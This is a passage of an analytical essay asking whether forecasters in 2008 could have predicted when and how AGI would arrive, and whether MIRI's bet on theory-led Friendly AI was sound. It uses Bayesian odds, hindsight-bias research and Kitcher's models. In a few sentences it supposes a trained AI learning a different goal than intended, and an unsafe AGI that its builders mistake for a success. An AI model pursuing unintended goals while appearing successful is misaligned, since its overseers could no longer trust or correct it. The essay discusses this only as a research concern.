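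Muehlhauser also traced many old forecasts to their sources. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people often exaggerate it. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. The failed forecasts are therefore evidence that the founders of AI were overconfident, but not that the field had spent fifty years promising AGI within twenty years, or that AGI was centuries away.

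### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala explained the poor record partly by distinguishing two kinds of forecast. Some forecasts predict when steady work, which they called "grind", will produce a result. A manager can estimate when a video game will be finished, despite the creativity involved, because the team has made games before and knows roughly how long each part takes. Moore's law is an extreme case, since it averages the efforts of thousands of engineers. Other forecasts predict when someone will have an insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have sought a proof since 1859 and rarely try to predict when one will be found.

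Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI recounts a similar forecast by the mathematician David Hilbert in the early 1920s. Hilbert told an audience that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians proved the last of these a few years later, but Fermat's theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open in 2008. Hilbert knew exactly what each proof had to establish, whereas AGI researchers could not state which insights they were missing.

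In his talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) applied the distinction to forecasts based on hardware. These forecasts leave out the software, though they look like forecasts of steady work because they extend a reliable curve. A forecaster may treat AGI as steady work only after showing that no new insight is necessary. Armstrong thought that scanning and simulating a brain came closest to meeting this condition, since its supporters had broken the job into engineering steps. Yet his colleague Anders Sandberg's estimates of when this approach would succeed were spread over the whole century.

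One can get a sense of how little the age of an unsolved problem reveals from a crude rule that the astrophysicist Richard Gott published in 1993. Assume that the present is a random moment in the problem's life. If people have worked on it for T years, the probability that it stays unsolved for another t years is

T / (T + t).

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, T was 52 in 2008, so the rule gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2014, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2476. The rule ignores everything people knew about AI. A forecaster needed a reason to narrow this range, and the hardware trend gave her one for putting more weight on the next few decades.

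This is also a problem for the insight-driven view. If AGI depends on an insight, nobody can predict when that insight will come, and the Singularity Institute could not know that it would come before someone built AGI by cruder methods. Yudkowsky accepted uncertainty about when AGI would arrive more readily than uncertainty about how it would be built.

### Tetlock and the limits of expertise

Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but AGI forecasters got none, because the event would happen once, decades later.

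Psychologist Philip Tetlock had measured how experts do under somewhat better conditions. Over about twenty years, he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance on average and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and kept correcting themselves, and did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

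Tetlock's experts mostly forecast politics a few years ahead, so his error rates do not transfer directly to AGI. But his results are a reason to discount the confidence of anyone who argued from a single principle, whether Kurzweil's law of accelerating progress or the lesson of *Artificial Addition*.

Computer chess is a closer case. At the 1989 world championship for chess programs, David Levy asked the participants when a program would beat the human champion. Of the 43, one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, 28 named years after 1997, and one said never. Eleven of the 28 chose 2010 or later, although programs had improved steadily for two decades and people who simply extended the trend came very close. Most of the participants, who knew more about chess programs than almost anyone, would have done better with that method, but forecasters of AGI had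 no comparable trend to extend.

### Shulman's question to Legg

Carl Shulman questioned whether Legg could justify a 90% range as narrow as 2018 to 2036. He asked whether most people of comparable ability and knowledge would give similarly narrow forecasts. He thought they would not, and that Legg therefore needed a good explanation of why their conclusions differed from his.

Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, but he admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect, both in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all three subjects. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with strong credentials in AI and the study of the mind, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90% figure.

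Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He recalled that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science, a field Legg did not expect to help much with AGI. When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he had read, Legg said not a lot. The examples people had sent him seemed shaky and speculative, and he thought the solid progress was coming from machine learning and neuroscience. Another commenter had spent the year reading neuroscience papers and found nothing that seemed distinctly relevant to AGI.

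Legg had a reason to prefer his own fields, and a specialist may be right to ignore a critic who works on the wrong problem. But whether cognitive science was the wrong problem was in dispute, and Legg admitted that he knew little about that field. The people who agreed with him mostly shared his premises and had learned from many of the same sources. Muehlhauser suspected that Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts had influenced many of the expert opinions that later seemed to confirm them. A forecaster who had already counted the hardware trend should therefore give those opinions less than full weight.

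If Legg had given equal weight to a peer who put only 30% on the same nineteen years, his probability for that period would have fallen from 90% to 60%. Even the enthusiasts at AGI-09 were much less certain than Legg, since their median dates for 10% and 90% probability were 55 years apart. Armstrong later gave an 80% probability to a range of 5 to 100 years from 2012. A forecaster in 2008 could reasonably have favoured the middle of the century, but confidence in a range of a decade or two required better evidence than anyone had.

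### What experts believed about the route

Hardly anyone had asked experts how AGI would come about. The Dartmouth speakers argued over methods without settling on one. McCarthy still favoured logic, and Pat Langley wanted AI to return to its roots in psychology. David Mumford and Eugene Charniak replied that probabilistic methods had been displacing logic, and that statistics had taken over language processing because it worked. That last point deserved more weight because it was more a report of results than an opinion.

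The AGI-09 survey did have a question about the route to AGI. The eight options included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory and a design that integrates several approaches. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported in *How long until human-level AI?* that a majority preferred the integrative design. Among the specific techniques, probability theory had the most supporters, but none had many. Ben Goertzel was himself building an integrative design and helped to organise the AGI conferences, so he had probably attracted people who shared his preference. Respondents also could not answer that almost any general method would work once computers were fast enough, because the options were kinds of software.

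Many of the respondents believed that progress required theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated and capable researchers, and that large sums of money would not produce these breakthroughs. Some thought that massive funding would slow the work down. This was the closest the experts came to endorsing the Singularity Institute's bet. Goertzel and colleagues considered the scepticism about money sincere, because the respondents stood to gain from more funding. But many respondents worked alone or in small groups, which gave them an obvious reason to believe that small groups can succeed.

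Mainstream researchers mostly doubted that neural networks would lead to AGI, and a forecaster had to weigh that. But they were just as doubtful that a theory of intelligence would. If a forecaster halves her probability for each route, the chance of AGI falls, but the relative odds of the two routes stay the same.

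## How an ideal forecaster would have combined the evidence

The ideal forecaster is an imagined person who knows everything public by the end of 2008, weighs it without bias and states probabilities. This forecaster would have treated when AGI would arrive and how people would build it as separate questions.

She could distinguish three main routes to AGI. Builders might design it from a theory of intelligence. They might apply general methods with vast computing power and get a system they only partly understand. Or they might scan a human brain and copy it neuron by neuron.

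She would also need a rule for telling the first two routes apart, because every learning program rests on some theory. Hinton's group, for example, derived its training method from the mathematics of belief networks. She could ask the builders why their finished system reasons well. If they can explain only how they trained it, the AGI came from general methods. Some designs, such as the mixtures of techniques popular at the AGI-09 conference, fit none of the three routes.

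### How the date affects the route

Suppose the forecaster sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance that general methods produce the first AGI. The probability of both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, because the probability of two things together cannot exceed the smaller of their separate probabilities or fall below their sum minus one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). To narrow this range, she has to work out how the date and the method depend on each other.

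The date of AGI and the odds that theory gets there first are linked, because a theorist could have the decisive idea in any year, whereas general methods need enough computing power. In a simple illustration, theorists have a 1% chance of reaching AGI in each year from 2009, while general methods have no chance until the end of 2020 and a 3% chance each year after that. Theorists then have an 11% chance of succeeding before general methods become possible. If they don't, they still have about a one in four chance of getting there first, which brings their overall chance to about a third. If computing power is insufficient until the end of 2050 instead, their overall chance rises to about a half. So anyone who thought that AGI would need far more computing than Moravec estimated should have expected it later and given theory better odds.

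Copying a brain would probably come late. It needs computing power at the higher end of the estimates for the brain, and scanners that nobody had in 2008. If this route did produce AGI, it would most likely be after the other routes had failed for decades.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The standard rule for learning from evidence is to divide the earlier probability of a hypothesis and the evidence together by the earlier probability of the evidence. To compare two hypotheses, it is easier to use odds. Let G mean that general methods produce the first AGI, and T that theory-led design does. Applying the rule to both and dividing one result by the other gives

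P(G | E) / P(T | E) = [P(G) / P(T)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | T)].

P(G)/P(T) is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the forecaster considers the evidence E. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if G is true than if T is. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of general methods, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 favours theory. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x).

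### Evidence that overlaps

A forecaster can multiply ratios only if each one measures what its evidence adds to the evidence she has already counted. Suppose two experts both start at even odds and end at 3 to 1 for general methods. If they studied entirely different evidence, she should multiply their ratios and reach 9 to 1, or 90%. If they read the same report and nothing else, she should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

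*Combining Overlapping Information* deals with the more common case, in which experts share some of their information. Suppose two experts have read the same report, which has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each also has private evidence with a ratio of 1.5. Starting from even odds, the correct odds are 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Multiplying the experts' conclusions would count the report twice.

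Large numbers of experts do not solve this problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller set of independent ones. In a simple case, k forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. Together they are worth

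k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. If ρ is 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

The same problem affects the forecast of when AGI will arrive. The rough hardware calculation, with equal weight on each factor of ten, gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2056, although it generously assumes 48 more years of steady doubling. Gott's rule gives 48%. Interpolating between the median answers of the AGI-09 survey gives about 68%, and 18% of the votes in the Dartmouth poll were for dates within fifty years. The plain average is 54%. But people at an AGI conference had almost certainly seen the hardware forecasts, and counting the survey and the hardware calculation as one source lowers the average to 47%. Averaging is crude, and a share of votes is not quite a probability, but about even odds of AGI by the mid-2050s was a defensible forecast.

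### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody measured likelihood ratios for these kinds of evidence in 2008. The example compares only general methods and theory, at starting odds of 1 to 2, so theory starts out twice as probable as general methods.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of general methods to theory | Probability of general methods |
|---|---|---|---|
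| Starting point | | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
| Hardware trend | 1.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |
| Theory and argument | 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |
| Experiments and large projects | 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Expert opinion | 0.7 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |

If the forecaster reserves 15% for copying a brain and 10% for designs that fit none of the routes, general methods and theory split the rest almost evenly, at about 38% and 37%.

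The starting odds should reflect what she would believe before looking at any evidence about AI. Nearly every computer program in use in 2008 worked because a programmer understood the task, which is a reason to favour theory. The history of other technologies is mixed. Nuclear weapons were developed from physical theory, but engineers built steam engines for over a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics. Odds of 1 to 2 for general methods are a reasonable compromise, but the result depends heavily on this choice. With the same four ratios, even starting odds lead to 68% for general methods, and odds of 1 to 4 lead to 34%.

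The forecaster might give the hardware trend a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if she expected decades of steady doubling in 90% of the cases where general methods win and in 60% of the cases where theory wins, since theorists depend less on cheap computing. A ratio as high as 5 would imply that computing seldom becomes cheap in the cases where theory wins, and no evidence supported that.

There was a good deal of evidence from theory and argument, but it conflicted. A ratio of 1 reflects the balance of that evidence, meaning the direction it points in, which the Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. AIXI made a compact theory of intelligence look possible, while evolution, and a translation system built by people who knew no Arabic, made a theory of thinking look unnecessary. The case for learning seems slightly stronger, so 1.2 would be a fairer ratio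 and would raise the final result to 56%.

The ratio of 2 for experiments and large projects combines several kinds of evidence. One could assign 1.6 to the steady gains that learning and search programs made with more data or computing, 1.4 to the long failure of projects that began with a theory of thinking, and 0.9 to the fact that no learning program had shown any general ability. These multiply to about 2.

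A forecaster who thinks that results on narrow tasks reveal very little about general intelligence might choose 1.2 instead of 2 and end at 39%, while one impressed by gains in fields as different as chess and translation might choose 3 and end at 61%. Either forecaster must avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, Moravec's observation that programmers handed more of the work to learning procedures as machines got faster could go under hardware or experiments, but not both.

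The 0.7 for expert opinion is the hardest ratio to defend. Mainstream experts doubted both routes, and their doubts about neural networks came largely from disappointing results that the forecaster has already considered. The remaining evidence is mainly that many of the 21 AGI-09 respondents hoped for a theoretical breakthrough, and a ratio of 0.9 would be enough to account for it. Together with 1.2 for theory, this would bring the probability of general methods to 62%.

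### What near-certainty would take

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To get there from odds of 1 to 2, the four ratios would have to multiply to 38. If the ratios for hardware, theory and experts stay as they are in the table, the ratio for experiments would have to be about 36, which requires results that would almost never have appeared if theory were going to win. A single learning program might have justified such a ratio if it had kept improving on dozens of unrelated tasks as its makers added computing power, and had come close to human performance, but nobody had built one.

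A forecaster can reach a likelihood ratio of 38 more easily by multiplying together nine ratios of 1.5. Someone who reads nine books that extend the same hardware curve, and treats each as new evidence, will do this and become nearly certain from one modest clue.

To reach 95% in favour of theory, a forecaster would have needed an experiments ratio of about 0.1. A small program written from an explicit theory that learned arithmetic, language and planning on a desktop computer could have justified that ratio, as could a proof that general methods need more computing than engineers could ever supply. Without such evidence, a forecaster who accepted the ratios in the table would have had to favour theory by 40 to 1 before looking at any evidence. *Artificial Addition*, taken literally, puts the odds of general methods at zero, and no experiment could change those odds because zero times any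 ratio is still zero.

### Hindsight bias

The suggested corrections to the ratios for theory and expert opinion both favour the route that has since made more progress, which is a reason to suspect hindsight bias. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this bias.

In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them received a false report. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes based on the passage.

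Students who had read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all his events. In every one, the reported outcome gained probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The average report raised an outcome's odds as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.96 would. Less expected outcomes tended to gain more.

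The reports also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and their probability estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher. In the third, students had to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

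FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of this work, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the wider subject, so the bias is better established than its exact size. But a factor of 1.96 is about as large as the strongest ratio in the worked example, and anyone who unknowingly applied it would raise the probability of general methods from 51% to 67%.

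People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, when the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. AI researchers' writings from 2008 are therefore better evidence of what they expected than their recollections today.

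Naming evidence that pointed the other way can reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which doctors learned the correct diagnosis of a case. Those who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. The method works best with two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible.

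Two such facts from 2008 are enough to make the opposite outcome feel possible again. Programs with built-in knowledge of images recognised digits better than Hinton's deep belief network, and Pearl had changed much of AI with a theory. A forecaster who forgets these facts will set her ratio for experiments too high.

A second check is to ask what the same reasoning would have predicted in 1988. Backpropagation had recently revived interest in neural networks, and computers were getting faster at a similar rate. A forecaster who expected only that learning from examples would replace handwritten rules would have been right about speech recognition, reading print and, by 2008, translation, but a forecast of AGI within twenty years would have been wrong. The argument for theory also looked good in 1988, the year of Pearl's book, but twenty years later nobody could say how many more insights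 of that kind AGI would need. The comparison with 1988 therefore gives more reason to distrust early dates for AGI than to prefer one route over the other.

Yudkowsky knew this research and retold the Gurkha experiment in his post *Hindsight bias*. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his imagined argument with the Moravec of 1988, is a version of the second guard. The Eliezer in that dialogue has Yudkowsky's general rules of reasoning from 2021 but none of the knowledge he gained after 1988. Fischhoff's students could not put aside a single sentence about a war, so it is doubtful that any author can put aside thirty years of AI research. The dialogue also gives the wrong date for Moravec's forecast, which shows that it is easy to invent a version of an old argument that failed. Anyone using this guard should therefore take the argument from a text written at the time.

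People can still learn from outcomes. Roese and Vohs distinguish using later knowledge to make present plans, which is sensible, from using it to judge people who could not have had it.

### Whether there is one right probability

Even a forecaster free of hindsight bias may not have a single correct answer. Fischhoff wrote that there is no unequivocal way to assign probabilities to unique events. No one can disprove a claim that the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%, because the absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100%.

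Philosophers disagree about whether there is a single right answer. Darren Bradley describes the two sides as Uniqueness, the view that a given body of evidence allows exactly one rational degree of belief in any hypothesis, and Permissivism, the view that it can allow many. The idea of an ideal forecaster who arrives at 51% seems to assume Uniqueness.

An example by the philosopher Adam Elga makes Permissivism attractive. A stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste. Careful thought seems unlikely to lead every rational person to the same probability that the next object will be toothpaste. The starting odds in the worked example have the same problem, since they depend on whether a forecaster compares AGI to ordinary software, steam engines or nuclear weapons.

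In 2018 Schultheis raised a problem for Permissivism. Suppose a forecaster knows that the rational range is roughly 40% to 60%, but isn't sure exactly where it ends. A belief of 60% might fall outside the range, while 50% is safely inside, so she seems to have no good reason to hold 60%. Bradley argues that Permissivists can answer this objection, and that the dispute depends on whether people should be certain that their own degrees of belief are rational. If Schultheis is right, the forecaster should move towards the middle of the range she can defend.

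She could also report the range itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's description of this approach, a committee represents one person's beliefs. Each member has precise probabilities, and all members update on the same evidence. The philosopher Mark Kaplan defends something similar because he thinks people who insist on a single number claim more than their evidence supports.

For the question of 2008, the committee could include anyone whose inputs fall within these limits:

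| Input | Least favourable to general methods | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| Hardware trend | 1.2 | 2 |
| Theory and argument | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Experiments and large projects | 1.2 | 3 |
| Expert opinion | 0.6 | 1 |
| Resulting probability of general methods | 19% | 89% |

The range is wide because the estimates at each end use inputs that all favor the same side. Most combinations of inputs give odds much closer to even.

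A forecaster who reports a range of odds still has to judge which starting odds to include. If she includes every positive number, no evidence can change her range. Evidence that doubles the odds, for example, has no effect, because doubling every positive number gives all the positive numbers again. She therefore has to exclude some starting odds as unreasonable, and her reasons will be much like those someone else gives for choosing a single number.

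She also cannot safely replace the members with their average. Suppose one member gives a probability of one third to AGI by 2050 and one third to general methods, while another gives two thirds to each. Each member regards the date and the route as independent. The averages are one half and one half, so independence would put the probability of both at 25%. But the members' own probabilities for both average 28%. Averaging therefore introduces a link between date and route that neither member accepts.

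Even if only a range can be defended, a good deal can still be concluded. No member of the committee gives either route as much as 95%, so near-certainty about either was unreasonable. All of them think the experiments favoured general methods, although they disagree about how much. The evidence in 2008 justified neither of the opposite beliefs that people held about the route, and permissivism offers those people little support. Tokhadze (2023), in *The Uniqueness thesis*, defends the view that the same evidence can justify different degrees of belief, but never both believing a claim and believing its negation.

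The range does not always affect practical choices. If a research plan is the best option at both 19% and 89%, the forecaster can choose it without settling on a number. She has to consider what she would lose by being wrong if the plan is best at only one end.

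## Whether the bet made sense at those odds

A researcher's choice of project should depend on how much she would raise its chance of success by joining. Suppose a thousand people are working on a method with a 60% chance of success, and three people are working on another with a 2% chance. One more person might raise the first chance to 60.01% and the second to 2.2%. If success is worth the same either way, she would do twenty times as much good by joining the three. So the Singularity Institute could have accepted that general methods were more likely than theory to produce the first AGI and still have been right to work on theory.

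### What the Institute had to assume

The Institute's bet could succeed only if a small team could build AGI from a theory, do so before anyone else built AGI in another way, and end up with something much safer. The first two chances multiply, so if a small team had a 2% chance of ever building AGI this way, and a 5% chance of being first if it did, its work raised the chance of principled AGI coming first by 0.1 percentage points.

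Pearl's work shows that one person can supply an idea a whole field lacks. But he solved one problem, and the Institute would have had to solve many and then build the machine. Outsiders doubted that it was making progress. One critic later asked the Institute online what it would do about its lack of rigour, and claimed that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had said that building Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of AGI, so AI researchers should have been able to recognise good work on it. Their silence is some evidence that the Institute wasn't producing such work, though weaker evidence than it would be in another field, because most of them avoided AGI altogether.

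Legg had already given reasons to doubt that the Institute would finish first, or that its theory would fit the design of whoever did.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been arguing against the Institute's plan since 2004, questioned the safety assumption. He argued that a small team could never be justifiably confident that it had found every hidden flaw in its design. A cautious team would therefore never switch its AI on, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that switched it on anyway would be reckless. Dai was discussing the plan as it stood around 2013, but his argument doesn't depend on anything learned after 2008.

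His dilemma is less decisive if the team is in a race. Suppose it thinks its AI has a 70% chance of being safe, and that a careless rival will finish one next month with a 20% chance. Switching on its own AI is a terrible gamble, but waiting is worse. One reader similarly replied to Dai that listing a very bad plan's faults isn't enough to reject it if every other plan may be worse. Even an international project would have to decide what the AI should value, would probably miss hidden flaws, and would give a few people enormous power.

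### An example with invented numbers

The Institute's staff could also have studied how to improve the safety of AGI built by general methods. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody estimated them in 2008.

Suppose that theoretical work raises the chance of principled AGI coming first by 0.1 points, as above. Suppose also that the chance of a good outcome is 70% if principled AGI comes first and 20% if something else does, a safety gain of 50 points. The work then raises the overall chance of a good outcome by

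0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 points.

Now suppose that the same people could instead make AGI built by general methods 0.2 points safer, and that general methods have a 40% chance of coming first, close to the ideal forecaster's 38%. That adds

0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 points.

On these numbers, the Institute should have worked on the safety of general methods. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others fixed, for theory to be the better choice.

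| Assumption | Value in the example | Theory is better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance that theory comes first | 0.1 points | above 0.16 points |
| Safety gain if theory comes first | 50 points | above 80 points |
| Chance that general methods come first | 40% | below 25% |
| Increase in the safety of general methods | 0.2 points | below 0.125 points |

Only the third row depends on the forecast of the route. After the ideal forecaster sets aside a quarter of the probability for other routes, her defensible range is about 14% to 67%, which includes values on both sides of 25%. At 14%, she would lose about 0.02 points by choosing general methods over theory, while at 67% she would lose about 0.08 by choosing theory. Someone unsure of the odds therefore risked less by preparing for general methods. But a forecaster at the low end would probably also think that theory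 responds better to extra work, which would increase the loss from neglecting it.

The 0.2 in the last row is high for 2008. No trained system had any general ability, so researchers would have had to guess what they were trying to make safe. If guessing halved the effect of their work, theory would come out slightly ahead, at 0.05 points to 0.04. But hardly anyone was working on the problem, so the first people to take it up could expect to find the easy ideas. For instance, they could have asked, without needing a powerful computer, how a system trained on examples might learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

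The first row has the least evidence behind it, and nothing known in 2008 could have settled a disagreement about it. A forecaster who gave the team a 4% chance of success instead of 2% would get 0.2 points and prefer theory, while one who gave it 0.2% would get 0.01 points and consider theoretical work nearly worthless.

The example also leaves out harm, since a theory that explains intelligence helps careless builders too. If published results made AGI built by general methods just 0.1 points less safe, that would subtract 0.04 points and cancel most of the benefit. The Institute could reduce this risk by keeping results secret, but then other researchers couldn't check or use them.

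### Legg's "one horse"

In a 2009 blog post, Legg wrote that, from outside, the Institute seemed to consider AGI so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He called this betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail.

He proposed an organisation that would act like a venture capital firm and back several promising AGI teams. It would drop teams that made no progress and take on others with new ideas. Meanwhile, researchers would develop general ideas about AGI safety. Once a team started to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

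The backers would not need to know in advance which route leads to AGI, and safety researchers would eventually have a real design to study. The general safety ideas are the most attractive part because, if they made every kind of AGI 0.1 points safer, the gain would be 0.1 points whatever the odds of each route. That is more than either option adds in the example.

However, Legg's organisation would also pay people to build AGI sooner, and Yudkowsky already counted cheaper computing as a harm. He also thought safety had to restrict the design from the beginning, whereas Legg's plan leaves the most important safety work until a team is close to success, when it has the strongest reasons to hurry. If the successful team worked for someone else, Legg's organisation could offer it only general ideas.

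The plan also required far more money than the Institute had. The Institute spent around $500,000 a year, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell's notes of a conversation with it (GiveWell, 2011). Splitting that among five teams would have given each about $100,000, enough for perhaps one or two researchers. Legg's criticism is therefore stronger as an argument about what donors should fund than as advice on how the Institute should have divided its budget.

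### When a field gains from an unpopular approach

A field can spread its bets even if each group in it makes only one. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher worked out when a field should do this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all use the method they agree is the more promising of two, but it is the wrong one, and they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but together they would have done better if some had used the other method.

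In the simpler of his two models, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance of success with unlimited people and k measures how quickly it responds to extra ones. He assumed for simplicity that at most one of the two methods can succeed. If N people are available and the methods have prospects p₁ and p₂, the best number to put on the more promising one is

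n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.05, and the prospects are 40% and 10%. The formula assigns 64 people to the better method and 36 to the worse. This split gives a 47% chance that one of the methods succeeds, compared with 40% if everyone uses the better method. With only 20 researchers, all of them should use the better method, because each extra person still adds more there than on the worse one.

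Kitcher's real examples include continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, and Kitcher thought geology was better off for it. He thought chemistry likewise benefited from Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had abandoned it, even though the theory was false. A community may need some members to work on ideas that look inferior, and they can do so without believing those ideas are likely to be true. Kitcher added that ambition or stubbornness can also lead people to work on such ideas.

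This is a good answer to Legg. There were thousands of AI researchers in 2008, and the field lost almost nothing when a handful of people worked on a theory of safe AGI. Perhaps somebody should have tried, even if the Institute was almost certain to fail.

Whether the bet made sense depends on how the chance of success grows as more people join. In Kitcher's second model, extra people add little until the group reaches a critical mass. Suppose that 100 people are enough to realise a method's full prospects, and only five are working on it. In the first model, with k at 0.05, the five realise 22% of those prospects. In the second, they realise 0.7%. If the method's prospects are 10%, its chance of success is 2.2% in the first model and 0.07% in the second. If understanding intelligence takes thousands of small insights, as Hanson believed, the second model is closer to the truth. In that case,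 a person who leaves the popular method without colleagues achieves almost nothing, though Kitcher observed that a laboratory director can solve this problem by bringing a whole team along. Yudkowsky's plan to recruit and train young researchers makes more sense on this model than his solitary work does.

Kitcher also assumed that chemists can recognise a correct answer and that everyone benefits whichever method finds it. Neither assumption holds for AGI as Yudkowsky saw it. An unsafe AGI built by general methods would end the search in disaster, and its builders might mistake it for a success until it was too late. Spreading researchers over more methods gives a field more ways to reach AGI, but only some of them could produce a safe one.

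Kitcher's argument also does not favor theory in particular. Neural networks were unpopular in 2008 too, and the safety of trained general systems was more neglected than either. A donor persuaded by the argument would have had reason to fund a few people in all three areas.

Later philosophers dropped the assumption that researchers know how promising each method is. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised Kitcher's approach, and Weisberg's research summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes the models he used instead. In these models, research approaches are points in a landscape that scientists discover only by exploring it. This suits AGI better, since nobody in 2008 knew how promising theory was. A failed project is still useful in such a landscape if the scientists report what they found.

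### How far the Institute hedged

The Institute hedged more than its rhetoric suggested. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that from about 2006 to 2012 it focused mainly on building communities and fields of study concerned with existential risk and good reasoning, and that it began to concentrate on foundational research in 2013. This account is retrospective, but GiveWell's notes from 2011 support it. They describe outreach as laying the groundwork for a future Friendly AI team. Yudkowsky's salary was about $80,000, a sixth of the budget, while a visiting fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, more than a third of the budget.

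People who learned about AI risk through this work could later turn to whichever kind of AGI seemed likely, so most of the Institute's spending did not depend on the theoretical approach producing AGI first. The remaining bet on theory cost little, which makes it easier to defend as one of the field's many attempts than as a plan for saving the world.

In 2008, the Institute and Ben Goertzel's company Novamente even provided the first funding for another AGI design, OpenCog, an open-source project based on Novamente's software. This spread the Institute's bets on how AGI would work, but it hardly reduced the danger, given that Yudkowsky expected other people's AGI projects to be fatal.

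Other strategies did not rely on any AGI design. In 2004 Dai had suggested that the Institute publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and study how to increase human intelligence, so that more capable people could deal with the problem later. According to Dai, Yudkowsky considered and rejected putting human enhancement first, though another participant in the discussion found the rejection fairly tepid. Enhancement would also have been a gamble because, as one of Dai's critics pointed out, more geniuses would probably speed up dangerous AI research along with safety research.

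The Institute lacked a condition for changing course. In his main texts of 2008, Yudkowsky names no result or date that would lead him to give up on theory. He could have said, for example, that he would move people to work on the safety of trained systems if one learning program kept improving at many unrelated tasks as its makers added computing power. Such a promise would have required no sacrifice in 2008, and it would have limited the loss if the bet went badly.

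Yudkowsky had changed his mind before without first writing down what would show he was wrong. By MIRI's account, its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to safety around 2003. That counts in his favour, but a group that relies on its leader to notice his mistakes has a weaker safeguard than one that has written down what would reveal them.

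### MIRI's account of its own research

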